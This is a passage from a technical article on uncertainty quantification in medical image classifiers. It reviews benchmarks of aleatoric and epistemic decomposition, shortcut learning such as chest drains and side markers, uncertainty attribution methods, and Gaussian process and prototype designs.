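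The formulas also work poorly for films that are both unclear and unfamiliar. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found inconsistencies in these measures and questioned whether the two parts should add up to a total. One problem is that the total for a yes/no question cannot exceed 1 bit. If every member gives a probability of 0.5 for a blurred film of a newborn, the aleatoric part is the full 1 bit and the epistemic part has to be zero, even if no member was trained on films of newborns.

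### Whether correlated scores are a sign of failure

Researchers call the two parts entangled if each also responds to the other's source of uncertainty. The best-known test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), compared eighteen uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Twelve of the methods produce the multiple predictions that the entropy formulas need. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores was at least 0.78, where 1 means both scores put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

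Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They accepted that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet. They also paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training images, and these two scores correlated at only 0.15.

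de Jong and colleagues object that if the true uncertainties rise and fall together, accurate estimates of them must do so too. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, provide evidence for this from a version of CIFAR-10 with about fifty human labels per image. They used the spread of those labels to calculate how much error even an ideal predictor would make, and how much extra error each model made. The two quantities correlated at 0.87. A correlation of 0.88 between the estimated scores on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of failure. The ImageNet result still looks too high if the estimate of 0.45 is right.

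In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), including Mucsányi, replaced the outcomes in 13 real data tables with values generated from known functions and noise, so that they knew the true uncertainty. Against one common definition of epistemic uncertainty, they found less excess correlation than the 2024 benchmark had suggested. But the 17 methods varied widely in accuracy, with rank correlations between their epistemic scores and the true values ranging from 0.16 to 0.69. The methods with the least excess correlation were not consistently the most accurate. The experiments used no images and predicted quantities instead of classes, so the figures may not carry over to X-rays.

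A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty and see which score changes. de Jong and colleagues retrained networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. Separately, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which should mainly change aleatoric uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric score rose as the training set grew, although the photographs were no more ambiguous.

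Their ImageNet results were more encouraging, but only for the epistemic score. In an ensemble trained from scratch, this score fell as training data increased and hardly responded to shuffled labels (a correlation of 0.015 with the resulting loss of accuracy). The aleatoric score still correlated with the amount of training data (0.947). So the epistemic label was justified for that ensemble, at least on average over the dataset, but the aleatoric label was not.

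Starting from a pre-trained network made the sources of uncertainty much harder to tell apart. De Jong's team took three copies of a network trained on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10. Each score then correlated above 0.9 with the kind of change it should have ignored, and the epistemic scores were very small, probably because the copies shared a starting point and made similar predictions. This matters for hospitals because developers often build medical classifiers from pre-trained networks.

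### Results on chest X-rays

Baur and colleagues tested 13 methods on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest films with labels for 14 findings. They applied each method to a small vision transformer and a small convolutional network (the older design for images), except two that work only with transformers. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. They evaluated the methods on six tasks: spotting altered images, identifying labels marked "uncertain", predicting which answers were wrong, choosing which cases to leave unanswered, and two measures of calibration.

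The main test of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty used altered images, because epistemic uncertainty should rise for unfamiliar inputs. On this test, the epistemic score beat the aleatoric score for only three of nine methods on the vision transformer, and clearly beat it for four of seven on the convolutional network. For the other methods, the aleatoric score often did as well or better. Ensembles were the most reliable methods across both networks, including a kind that needs less computation and whose members share most of their layers.

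The alterations complicate this result because they included motion blur and masks that hid part of the film. Baur's team elsewhere gives motion artefacts as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, so an aleatoric score that rises on a blurred film may be working correctly. A fairer test would use sharp but unfamiliar films, such as films of newborns for a system trained on adults.

Almost all methods produced significantly correlated scores, but the correlations were mostly weaker than on ImageNet. On altered films, some were negative, including those for ensembles of convolutional networks. Baur's team treats any substantial correlation as a failure of the split, which is too strict if ambiguous films are also the ones least like the model's training data.

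The scores were also poor at picking out labels marked "uncertain", and this result is harder to explain away. Even when Baur's team chose the best of each method's three scores (total, aleatoric and epistemic), nearly all the AUCs fell between 0.58 and 0.62, only slightly better than chance (0.5). A clinic could not rely on such a score to find the films that are hard to interpret. Better labels might help. In experiments on text, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that the aleatoric score tracked human disagreement only where the dataset recorded that disagreement.

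Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty does not make a model's probabilities trustworthy. On the convolutional network, the evidential method's epistemic score was clearly better than its aleatoric score at spotting altered films. But its expected calibration error was about 0.4, while nearly every other method stayed below 0.04.

### Results on outlined images

More direct evidence about ambiguity comes from segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to a structure such as a tumour. When several doctors outline the same structure, their disagreement shows where the image is ambiguous. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) used three such datasets: lung nodules on CT and throat tumours on MRI, each with four outlines per image, and structures in retinal photographs, with five.

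The study combined four ways of modelling ambiguity with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty should best match disagreement between doctors, and total uncertainty should be best calibrated. The study tested whether the expected score did best in each of the 19 workable combinations.

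Their proxy for entanglement compares the performance of the expected score, U_c, with that of the alternative, U_i:

Δ = s × (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

Here s is 1 if higher performance values are better and −1 if lower ones are better, as with calibration error. Δ is zero when the two scores perform equally, positive when the expected score performs better and negative when it performs worse. For example, if the epistemic score detects unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.9 and the aleatoric score with 0.6, Δ is 0.25.

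Christensen and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the absolute value of Δ. It does not measure whether the two scores depend on each other, and the task, the network's size and the entropy formulas can all affect it. The performance measure also affects it. With AUC, Δ is only 0.41 when the expected score is perfect and the alternative is no better than chance, although the scale runs to 1. The team considers comparisons between combinations more useful because the data, the task and the basic network stay the same.

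The expected score performed better than the alternative in most cases, a better result than in ValUES, an earlier segmentation benchmark. Differences in design may explain this. ValUES applied the entropy formulas even to models with no epistemic component, and it simulated ambiguity by flipping labels at random. Sixteen of Christensen's 19 combinations had an epistemic component, and the ambiguity came from real doctors. The expected score can also outperform the alternative while still mixing the two kinds of uncertainty. Outside the ensembles, the way a model handled ambiguity still affected how well it detected unfamiliar images.

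Ensembles had the best overall performance and the most favourable values of Δ. Christensen's team suggests that this is because each member starts from different random weights and is trained separately. Dropout and similar methods derive all their variants from a single training run, so the variants disagree less and some of the epistemic uncertainty is counted in the aleatoric score. An ensemble of ordinary segmentation networks did very well on all three tasks without a special model of ambiguity.

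### Why the two parts mix

Some of the mixing comes from errors that all ensemble members share. *Position*, the source of the puzzle about two candidate models, examines networks that predict both a quantity and its noise. The noise they learn equals the true noise plus the squared error of the prediction. In one demonstration, an ensemble failed to fit a rapidly changing curve where the data had almost no noise. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty there were high and its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low, when the reverse was true.

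The chest classifier could fail in the same way. Suppose it cannot detect the thin line at the lung's edge, and half of the films it cannot tell apart show a pneumothorax. Every member learns to output about 0.5 for these films, and the formulas attribute all the uncertainty to the image, even though a radiologist might see the line at once.

Ensembles also miss part of the disagreement they are supposed to measure. *Position* notes that training every member on the same data leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which data happened to be collected. An archive from another year might have led all five networks to a different answer.

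Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the training objectives proposed for evidential networks do not reward accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) found that the networks' epistemic uncertainty scores depended closely on the strength of a penalty that the developer chooses. The same network design and data can therefore yield a high or a low score.

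Large networks trained on little data can also have too little epistemic uncertainty, a problem researchers call epistemic collapse. In theory, their epistemic uncertainty should be highest, because a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty in these networks was even lower on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, so using it to detect unfamiliar pictures was worse than guessing.

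Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble whose members have already been averaged. Such averaging would change how uncertainty is classified, as the numbers in the table above illustrate. Four networks that give 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01 have 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty when treated as four members. If a developer instead averages each 0.99 with a 0.01 and treats each pair as one member, both members give 0.5 and all the uncertainty becomes aleatoric, although the networks haven't changed.

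Kirsch confirmed the effect in ensembles of ensembles. He also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on handwritten digits, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This fits the idea that wide networks contain hidden disagreement but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove that this disagreement causes the collapse.

Christensen's team saw signs of the same problem in medical images. In every combination with an epistemic component, average epistemic uncertainty was less than a fifth of average aleatoric uncertainty, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant did not help.

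Epistemic scores can be small and still rank films usefully. In Kirsch's experiments with digits, wider networks had lower epistemic scores but were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. A hospital that upgrades to a larger network should therefore reset its cut-off for calling an expert, because far fewer films may reach the old one.

### What the label "the model lacks data" requires

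A developer who labels an output "the model lacks data" claims that more data of the right kind would reduce the error. The most direct test is to withhold a known group from training and then add it back. For the chest classifier, the developer could train without newborns and check that the epistemic score is high on their films. If the label is right, adding newborn films in stages should lower both the score and the error rate on new films of newborns, and adding the same number of adult films should help less. A lower score alone is not enough, because ensemble members can come to agree on the same mistake.

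The score should also stay roughly constant when the developer adds label noise, as in de Jong's experiment. The developer should repeat the tests on films without drains, on the exact network the hospital will use, and after any change in that network's size or starting weights.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs well isn't enough to show that a method can identify why a model is uncertain. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wines and tested whether epistemic scores could pick out red ones. The best methods reached an AUC of 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the training data. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances, no method exceeded 0.67 and the ranking of methods changed. Paplhám and colleagues found almost no relation on CIFAR-10 between how well methods detected unfamiliar images and how well they identified a model's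 avoidable error.

A high score also doesn't show the developer which films to collect. Paplhám's team used the true avoidable error, which no real system can know, to choose images for labelling from collections that included microscopy and plankton. The retrained models were generally no better than models retrained on randomly chosen images, and sometimes worse. An image with a large avoidable error can be so unusual that learning from it helps with few others.

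Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty also has to improve decisions. On two datasets where avoidable error and total error clearly differed, Paplhám's team tested how well methods chose which images to leave unanswered. Combining the aleatoric and epistemic scores brought methods only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than using the better score alone. A hospital could test the split itself by having radiologists read films with each label and retaking some of each where medically justified. Expert reading should help more with films labelled epistemic, and retaking with those labelled aleatoric. De Jong's team notes that people often have information the model lacks, such as a patient's history, so a doctor may be able to resolve a case that the model labels irreducibly ambiguous.

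Without such tests, a developer can still use the label "the networks disagree about this film", because the formula measures that disagreement. If the classifier chooses among several diagnoses, the method in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) can divide the epistemic score among them, and the label could then also name the diagnoses the networks disagree about.

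## How an uncertainty estimate differs from an explanation

Even a well-tested label such as "the networks disagree about this film" does not show which part of the film led to the prediction. A model's outputs alone often cannot show this, because two classifiers can give the same outputs for different reasons.

### Two classifiers with identical outputs

Suppose two classifiers detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays. One relies on the edge of the collapsed lung, and the other relies on the chest drain used to treat it. A hospital tests both on 1,000 X-rays, each from a different patient. Sixty show a pneumothorax, and those 60 patients are the only ones with a drain. Both classifiers give a probability of pneumothorax of 0.93 for each of those 60 X-rays and 0.03 for each of the others.

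Their predictive distributions are then the same for every test film x:

p_edge(y | x) = p_drain(y | x)

Entropy depends only on these probabilities, so it is also the same for both classifiers. Every measure that combines the probabilities with the true labels is the same too, including the expected calibration error, the Brier score, the AUC and the accuracy-coverage curve. Conformal prediction would give both classifiers the same threshold and prediction sets. Two ensembles also have equal aleatoric and epistemic scores if each member of one has a counterpart in the other with the same outputs.

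The two classifiers give different outputs if someone edits the drain out of a film and leaves the lung's edge in place. The first still gives 0.93, but the second gives 0.03. The edit reveals this difference because it creates a kind of film that the test set lacked. An uncertainty estimate describes the output for a film as it is, whereas an explanation has to account for how the output would change if the film were different.

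The argument applies only to scores computed from a model's outputs. A distance-based score also uses the network's internal features, which may differ between the two classifiers, but the difference wouldn't reveal which one relied on the drain. The example also works only if the outputs match exactly, and real archives usually include some untreated patients, about whom the two classifiers disagree. A tester who measures accuracy or calibration separately for those patients will notice the disagreement. An untreated patient's film is a natural version of the edited one. But the tester must already suspect the drain and know which films show one.

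### Chest drains in real archives

The gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found between treated and untreated patients also affected how reliable a positive result was. The model's positive results for pneumothorax were correct 90% of the time on films with a drain and 60% on films without one. A doctor who sees only "pneumothorax" on a screen cannot tell which figure applies.

The team also tried to find the gap automatically, by grouping the pneumothorax films according to the network's internal features and comparing error rates between groups. Drains appeared in 17% of films in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The algorithm had no drain labels, but a person would still have to look at the groups and recognise what set them apart. The same method failed to separate limb X-rays that showed metal hardware from those that didn't.

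Public archives rarely record whether a film shows a drain, so researchers often train a second network to label them. Kina and Petersen built a drain detector with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test films and discarded the films for which its predictions were uncertain. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a better detector, which found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. However, nobody checked the labels it gave to films from other hospitals. Researchers can therefore compare results for films with and without drains, but the work is laborious. It also doesn't reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups in which medical models fail do not always correspond to anything the developer has recorded.

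The shortcut is avoidable. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that first isolates the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. It performed about equally well with and without chest tubes. Seah and colleagues (2021), in *BMJ Open*, attributed the shortcut partly to the lack of drain labels in public training data. They tested a network with more comprehensive training, and its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981. No subgroup of patients showed a drop of more than 0.05, the threshold they had set in advance for a clinically important difference.

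### Side markers in COVID-19 films

The closest published equivalent to removing the drain comes from research on COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a common way of training COVID-19 classifiers early in the pandemic. Developers took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. The paper cites six studies that did this, including one by Ghoshal and Tucker on estimating uncertainty.

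The team trained similar networks on 408 positive films, mostly from scientific publications, and on negative films from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain. Heatmaps often highlighted the side markers, the letters that label left and right on a film, because their style differed between sources.

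The team then tested what the heatmaps suggested by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film. They measured the change in log odds, which is log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63 and the negative film's rose by 13.85. A fall of 5.63 would lower a score of 0.93 to about 0.05. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the markers on the positive film, and only four did on the negative one. These figures come from one pair of films, so they show that a marker can reverse the output but not how often it does.

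Testing at another hospital is not a complete safeguard either. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one collection to the other, so part of the performance on the Spanish films may also have come from shortcuts. Good calibration at a second hospital is therefore weak evidence, because that hospital may also position its sickest patients differently from other patients.

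A follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It uses networks that each respond to one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness, and tests whether they can separate positive from negative films. They could in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This result rules out only the tested shortcuts in those three collections. DeGrave's team had trained networks on films from one of them, BIMCV, combined with films from another archive in the same region, and those networks still did poorly elsewhere.

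### When an ensemble exposes a shortcut

Real ensembles may do better than the matched ones in the argument above, because their members can learn different features. Suppose three of five networks rely on the drain and two on the lung's edge. All five agree on treated patients, but on an untreated patient they might output probabilities of 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.95 and 0.95. The average is 0.40 and the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, of which 0.74 are epistemic. A hospital that sends films with high epistemic uncertainty to a radiologist would send this one.

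Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested whether shortcuts cause such disagreement. They sorted handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes and trained ensembles of three networks. In some versions of the data, they coloured images by class, which gave the networks a shortcut. They tested all the ensembles on zeros, which no network had seen. When at least 95% of the training images were coloured, the networks in an ensemble gave confident but conflicting answers to most of the zeros, and epistemic uncertainty was close to its maximum. Without the shortcut, epistemic uncertainty varied widely across the same zeros, and few caused complete disagreement.

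This is encouraging, but the drain is a different kind of shortcut. In the digit experiment each class had its own colour, so an image without colour matched no class, and each network's answer was largely arbitrary. Most chest films in the training set, however, have neither a drain nor a pneumothorax, so networks that rely on the drain will probably all give an untreated pneumothorax a low score. Because they would all make the same mistake, the epistemic uncertainty would stay close to zero.

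The networks are more likely to disagree if the archive contains enough untreated patients for some of them to learn the lung's edge, or if the developer deliberately trains them to differ. They are less likely to disagree if they start from the same pre-trained weights or if the shortcut, such as a bright tube, is much easier to learn than the disease. The length of training can matter too. When Wimmer and colleagues replaced the coloured images with a single coloured pixel that was always present, the networks disagreed at first and then began to agree as training continued. Disagreement could therefore reveal a shortcut early in training but not in the version that the hospital installs.

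Disagreement also has other causes, such as contradictory labels or an unusual patient. To link disagreement to the drain, a developer would have to compare epistemic scores on films of pneumothorax with and without drains, and then edit the drains out of some films. If the scores are the same in both groups, the networks may all have learned the lung's edge or may all have learned the drain. The developer could tell which only from the networks' accuracy on untreated patients or from the edited films.

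### What an explanation leaves out

Uncertainty estimates can also provide information that explanations lack. Suppose the classifier from the two-classifier argument that relies on the lung's edge reports a pneumothorax, and a faithful heatmap highlights a thin line near the top of the lung. The line is actually a skin fold, which can look very like the edge of a collapsed lung. The explanation correctly identifies what produced the output, but the diagnosis is wrong. To learn how often such lines are skin folds, the hospital needs to compare predictions with outcomes, as calibration does.

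Bhatt and colleagues distinguish procedural transparency, such as publishing the code or describing the training data, from algorithmic transparency, which concerns the model's behaviour. Researchers have mostly pursued algorithmic transparency through explanations. Bhatt's team argues that understanding a model's behaviour may not be enough to judge whether it is wrong or has learned too little for the task, and proposes uncertainty as a complementary form of transparency. For instance, a breast cancer model trained mostly on older women may make more mistakes on younger ones. A doctor or review board could take high epistemic uncertainty as a warning of this, whereas an explanation of a single prediction might look reasonable.

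In their view, an uncalibrated estimate cannot make a model transparent, because it gives people false information. A calibrated estimate can still fail if the display is badly chosen. They imagine a screen that shows a 95% interval for the stage of a cancer. If the intervals for many healthy patients include early-stage disease, doctors may start to ignore the model altogether.

None of this conflicts with the two-classifier argument. Bhatt's team makes a strong case for uncertainty as an addition to explanation. But it is a mistake for a developer to offer a calibrated probability as evidence of what the model looked at, because uncertainty estimates and explanations provide different kinds of transparency.

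### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Some methods try to join the two by asking which parts of an input make the model uncertain. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest change that would make the model more certain. Changing pixels directly tends to produce faint noise that lowers the uncertainty but looks meaningless to a person. CLUE therefore searches through a generative model, which compresses each image into a short code z and can draw a realistic image from any such code. It minimises

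L(z) = H(y | x_z) + d(x_z, x_0)

Here x_0 is the original image, x_z is the image generated from code z, H is the classifier's uncertainty about x_z, and d is the distance between the two images. In the main experiments, d was a weighted sum of the absolute differences between the images. The search starts from the original image's code, adjusts it for up to 35 steps, and then displays what has changed.

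Antorán's team tested CLUE on machine-learning graduate students, using tabular data about law students and criminal defendants. Each participant saw one case on which the model was uncertain and a comparison case on which it was certain, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. Participants were right 82.2% of the time when CLUE generated the comparison case, 62.2% when a person chose it, and 61.7% when it was random. A simpler method based on gradients did worst, at 52.8%. Each version had only ten participants. The study is good evidence that CLUE helps people anticipate a model's uncertainty, but it did not test whether they make better decisions.

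On chest films, how well this works would depend heavily on the generative model. In tests on handwritten digits, redrawing an image with a weak generative model was enough to lower the uncertainty estimate, and the display then highlighted details that the model could not reproduce. The edge of a collapsed lung is a fine line that such a model might fail to reproduce. A generative model trained on the hospital's archive may also have learned that drains and collapsed lungs go together. It might then remove both at once, and the radiologist could not tell which change had affected the uncertainty estimate.

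CLUE could still expose the shortcut in some films. For example, if a monitoring wire looks a little like a drain and the classifier gives 0.5, CLUE might erase the wire. But Antorán's team generated these explanations only for roughly the most uncertain fifth of cases, so an untreated patient with a confident score of 0.03 would not get one.

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, presents a faster method that needs no generative model. Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so the method first assigns each class its share of the uncertainty. It then traces those shares back through the logits to the pixels, in a single backward pass through each network. The pixel values add up to the total uncertainty.

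They tested it by blurring up to 2% or 5% of the pixels, starting with those with the highest values, and recording the largest fall in epistemic uncertainty. Across four collections of digits and everyday photographs, this fall averaged 61%, compared with 39% for CLUE. CLUE did slightly better on handwritten digits at the 5% limit, which suggests that its generative model worked less well on more complex images.

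Uncertainty can fall without the answer improving. Blurring the lung's edge could change an uncertain "pneumothorax" into a confident but wrong "no pneumothorax", and this would count as a success in the test. Also, when every network makes the same mistake, the method has no epistemic uncertainty to distribute, so every pixel gets a value of zero. A display that automatically rescales its colours to fit the values might then turn rounding errors into a convincing picture.

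### Using uncertainty to build or withhold an explanation

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the model would have given a different answer. For a film that scored 0.93, it would be a similar film that the classifier calls normal. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier argue in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that uncertainty can define what makes a counterfactual good. Low epistemic uncertainty indicates that the changed input resembles the training data, and low aleatoric uncertainty indicates that it clearly belongs to the new class. Their method raises the probability of the desired class while keeping both kinds of uncertainty low, and one version also penalises distance from the original.

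On nine tabular datasets, the version without distance reached the desired class more reliably and produced less ambiguous examples, but it changed the inputs too much. Adding distance made the examples closer and more stable, though somewhat more ambiguous and less reliable at reaching the desired class. This version was competitive with four existing methods, including CLUE. Sokol and colleagues did not test the method on images or with users. This kind of explanation is appealing for the chest classifier because it also works for confident predictions. If erasing the tube is the smallest change that turns the 0.93 prediction into "no pneumothorax", the counterfactual shows that the classifier uses the tube as a shortcut.

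Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use uncertainty to decide whether and how to explain a prediction. When epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the explanation and report that the model lacks training for the case. Otherwise, they give a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a list of important features if it is low. On ten tabular datasets, counterfactuals were usually closer to the original case when aleatoric uncertainty was high. The rank correlations between aleatoric uncertainty and distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 for the best of three ways of measuring that uncertainty. The correlations were weaker with the usual entropy formula and had the opposite sign in two datasets.

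The evidence for withholding explanations is mostly examples, such as an image so unlike any digit that its nearest counterfactual made no sense. Withholding them from doctors is sensible, but developers should still keep the hidden explanations, because a map that highlights a tube on an unfamiliar X-ray may be the first sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

Other methods estimate how uncertain the explanation is. Zhu and colleagues describe a method from Slack's team that gives each feature's importance a confidence interval, and one from Marx's team that returns a set of possible explanations. For the chest film, the first method might report that the drain accounts for 40% of the score, give or take 5 percentage points. A reader can learn from such an interval that a heatmap would look different if someone ran the method again.

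It is less clear what the interval refers to. Sokol and colleagues object that existing definitions mix variation from the model with variation from the explanation method's own randomness. A narrow interval also isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model, because a method that only traced the outlines in every film would produce nearly the same map each time, whichever classifier it was supposed to explain.

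### Which questions each can answer

The table assumes that the uncertainty estimate is calibrated on the hospital's own patients and that the explanation is faithful.

| An uncertainty estimate | An explanation | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| How often are films with this score diagnosed correctly? | Did the drain or the lung's edge produce the score? | Is the line on this film a lung edge or a skin fold? |
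| Which films should a radiologist check first? | What change to the film would reverse the answer? | Did the archive label the training films correctly? |
| Do the networks disagree about this film? | Do the networks agree for the same reason? | Do doctors miss fewer untreated patients when they use the model? |

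## Whether probabilistic and geometric designs make a model easier to understand

Some developers build an explanation or an uncertainty estimate into a network's design instead of adding one after the network is finished. The network might compare each film with stored cases, or place films in a space where distance has an intended meaning. Developers often call such a network interpretable, which can mean three things: that they have stated its mathematics clearly, that a quantity inside it has a fixed meaning, or that a person can use this quantity to predict what the network will do or to correct it.

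A design can satisfy one of these claims but not the others. The formula for a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a chest film fits on one line, but no radiologist could use a single pixel's weight to predict or correct anything.

Yang, Ratti and Guo (2026), in *A geometry-based deep equilibrium model for image restoration under multiplicative Gamma noise*, use "interpretable" in its mathematical sense. Their method removes the kind of noise common in ultrasound images, using an "explicit and interpretable regularizer", a penalty on implausible images that combines surface area and curvature. Certain settings turn this penalty into older ones that mathematicians already understand, and the team proves that the algorithm converges. This makes the mathematics clear, but the penalty also contains filters and functions that the model learns from data. Neither a convergence proof nor a restoration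 score can show whether a doctor could predict which faint details the method will remove.

### Gaussian processes on learned features

A Gaussian process bases its prediction for a new case on similar training cases, and its uncertainty on how far away those cases are. A function called the kernel converts distance into similarity. Suppose the kernel is k(d) = exp(−d²/2) and there is only one training film, with a known score of 1. Positive scores favour pneumothorax, and a score of 0 favours neither answer. For a new film at distance d,

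prediction = k(d) × 1

variance = 1 − k(d)²

| Distance from the training film | Prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

At distance 0, the new film gets the training film's score with no uncertainty. Far from the training film, the prediction returns to 0 and the variance to 1, their values without any data.

With many training films, the prediction is a weighted sum of their scores. The weights depend on how similar the new film is to each training film and how similar the training films are to one another, so near-duplicates share their influence. A developer can explain the prediction by listing the films with the largest weights.

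This account is only as good as its measure of distance. Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel doesn't give a useful one, so developers first pass each film through a network and apply the kernel to the resulting features. Bektaş and Gönen include these deep kernels among their interpretable designs. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) uses one to outline structures in medical images. It also models the bias and variability of the people who drew the training outlines. The kernel's formula can be simple, with one parameter for how quickly similarity falls with distance, but its input features have no names.

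The link to real patients also weakens as the training set grows. In that segmentation model, every pixel of every training image is a training input, so 100 images of 256 by 256 pixels would supply about 6.6 million inputs. An exact Gaussian process needs the similarity between every pair, so developers often summarise the training set with a few artificial inputs called inducing points. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) needed only ten for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. An inducing point is a position in feature space and need not match any real image. A developer could display the real film closest to it, but that film has no direct part in the calculation.

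A low variance means that a film is close to the training films, or to their stand-ins, in the features the network has learned. If the network relies on the chest drain, all films with drains lie close together whatever the lungs look like, and a new film with a drain gets a low variance. A list of the nearest films could still reveal this reliance, because a radiologist who saw a drain in every one would have reason to investigate.

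### When an unlike image lands on a training case

Suppose a network trained on adults gives a newborn's film the same features as one of its training films. The distance between them is 0, so the variance is 0, and the model's prediction comes with complete certainty even though its training data included no newborns. The formula is correct, but the network lost the difference between the two films when it computed their features.

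van Amersfoort and colleagues trace this failure, known as feature collapse, to the way deep kernels learn. Once the model fits the training data, it can still improve its training objective by lowering the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training films. With two films and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k(d)², which is 0.98 when the films are a distance of 2 apart and 0 when they coincide. Training therefore rewards the network for squeezing films together, and unfamiliar films can end up in the same place.

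The remedy is to make the network roughly preserve the distances between images:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

Here f(x) stands for the features of image x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper bound stops a small change in the image from changing the features a lot. The team encourages both bounds with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. The constrained models detected unfamiliar photographs much better than the unconstrained ones, but they also used different networks. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses this approach.

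However, these bounds preserve the distance between images as measured by pixel values, and developers introduced learned features to avoid relying on that distance. For a film of 224 by 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves the film a distance of 0.02 × 224 = 4.48. Drawing in a faint lung edge by changing 100 pixels by 0.3 each moves it only 0.3 × 10 = 3. The lower bound therefore guarantees more separation for a slightly brighter copy than for a film that newly shows disease. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) accepts distance in feature space as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty only under assumptions about that space, and this example suggests they are hard to meet for fine medical detail.

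The meaning of the variance also depends on how the developer approximates the Gaussian process, so two developers could both report a "Gaussian process variance" and mean different things by it. Van Amersfoort's team compared inducing points with SNGP, which approximates the kernel with a limited number of random waves. In a region without training data, SNGP's uncertainty was large after training on 1,000 points, but after a million it was as small as in regions full of data.

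Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested their method on a personalised-medicine benchmark in which a model recommends treatments but defers uncertain cases, and it outperformed the alternatives. This is some evidence that the variance is useful for choosing cases to review, but it does not show that a radiologist could predict which films will get a high variance. A hospital could test that the way Antorán's team tested CLUE, by showing people a few examples and asking them about new ones.

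### Prototype networks

Prototype networks present a prediction in the form "this looks like that case". *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) introduced an early version that compared images with prototypes in a learned feature space, and attributed the network's good performance to training's ability to adapt that space. That flexibility also makes the network harder to interpret, because distances in the learned space need not match what people see as similar.

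ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced for recognising birds and cars, compares parts of images. It converts a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors and compares each vector with learned prototypes, ten per species. If d is the distance between a vector and a prototype, their similarity is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

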